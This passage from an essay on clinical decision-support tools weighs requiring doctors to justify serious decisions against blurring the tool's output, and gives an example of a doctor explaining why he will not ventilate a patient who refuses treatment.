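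Caputo warns that procedures of this kind accumulate. A recent change to a single number in the American air quality standards took three years and needed a 200-page preamble. A hospital could limit the burden by requiring reasons only for serious decisions, whether or not the doctor followed the advice. It could ask the doctor for one fact about the patient that the tool did not have, and what difference that fact made. "No such fact found" would be an acceptable answer, though a doctor who gave it every time could expect to be questioned.

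No controlled trial seems to have compared that requirement with a change in the form of the output. But it directly requires what proponents hope a fuzzy output will encourage. If the screen showed "treat", the doctor might write: "He pulled off his mask and told the night nurse he had had enough. His daughter says he has felt this way for months. I am not ventilating him." A colleague who doubted the doctor's account could check it with the nurse.
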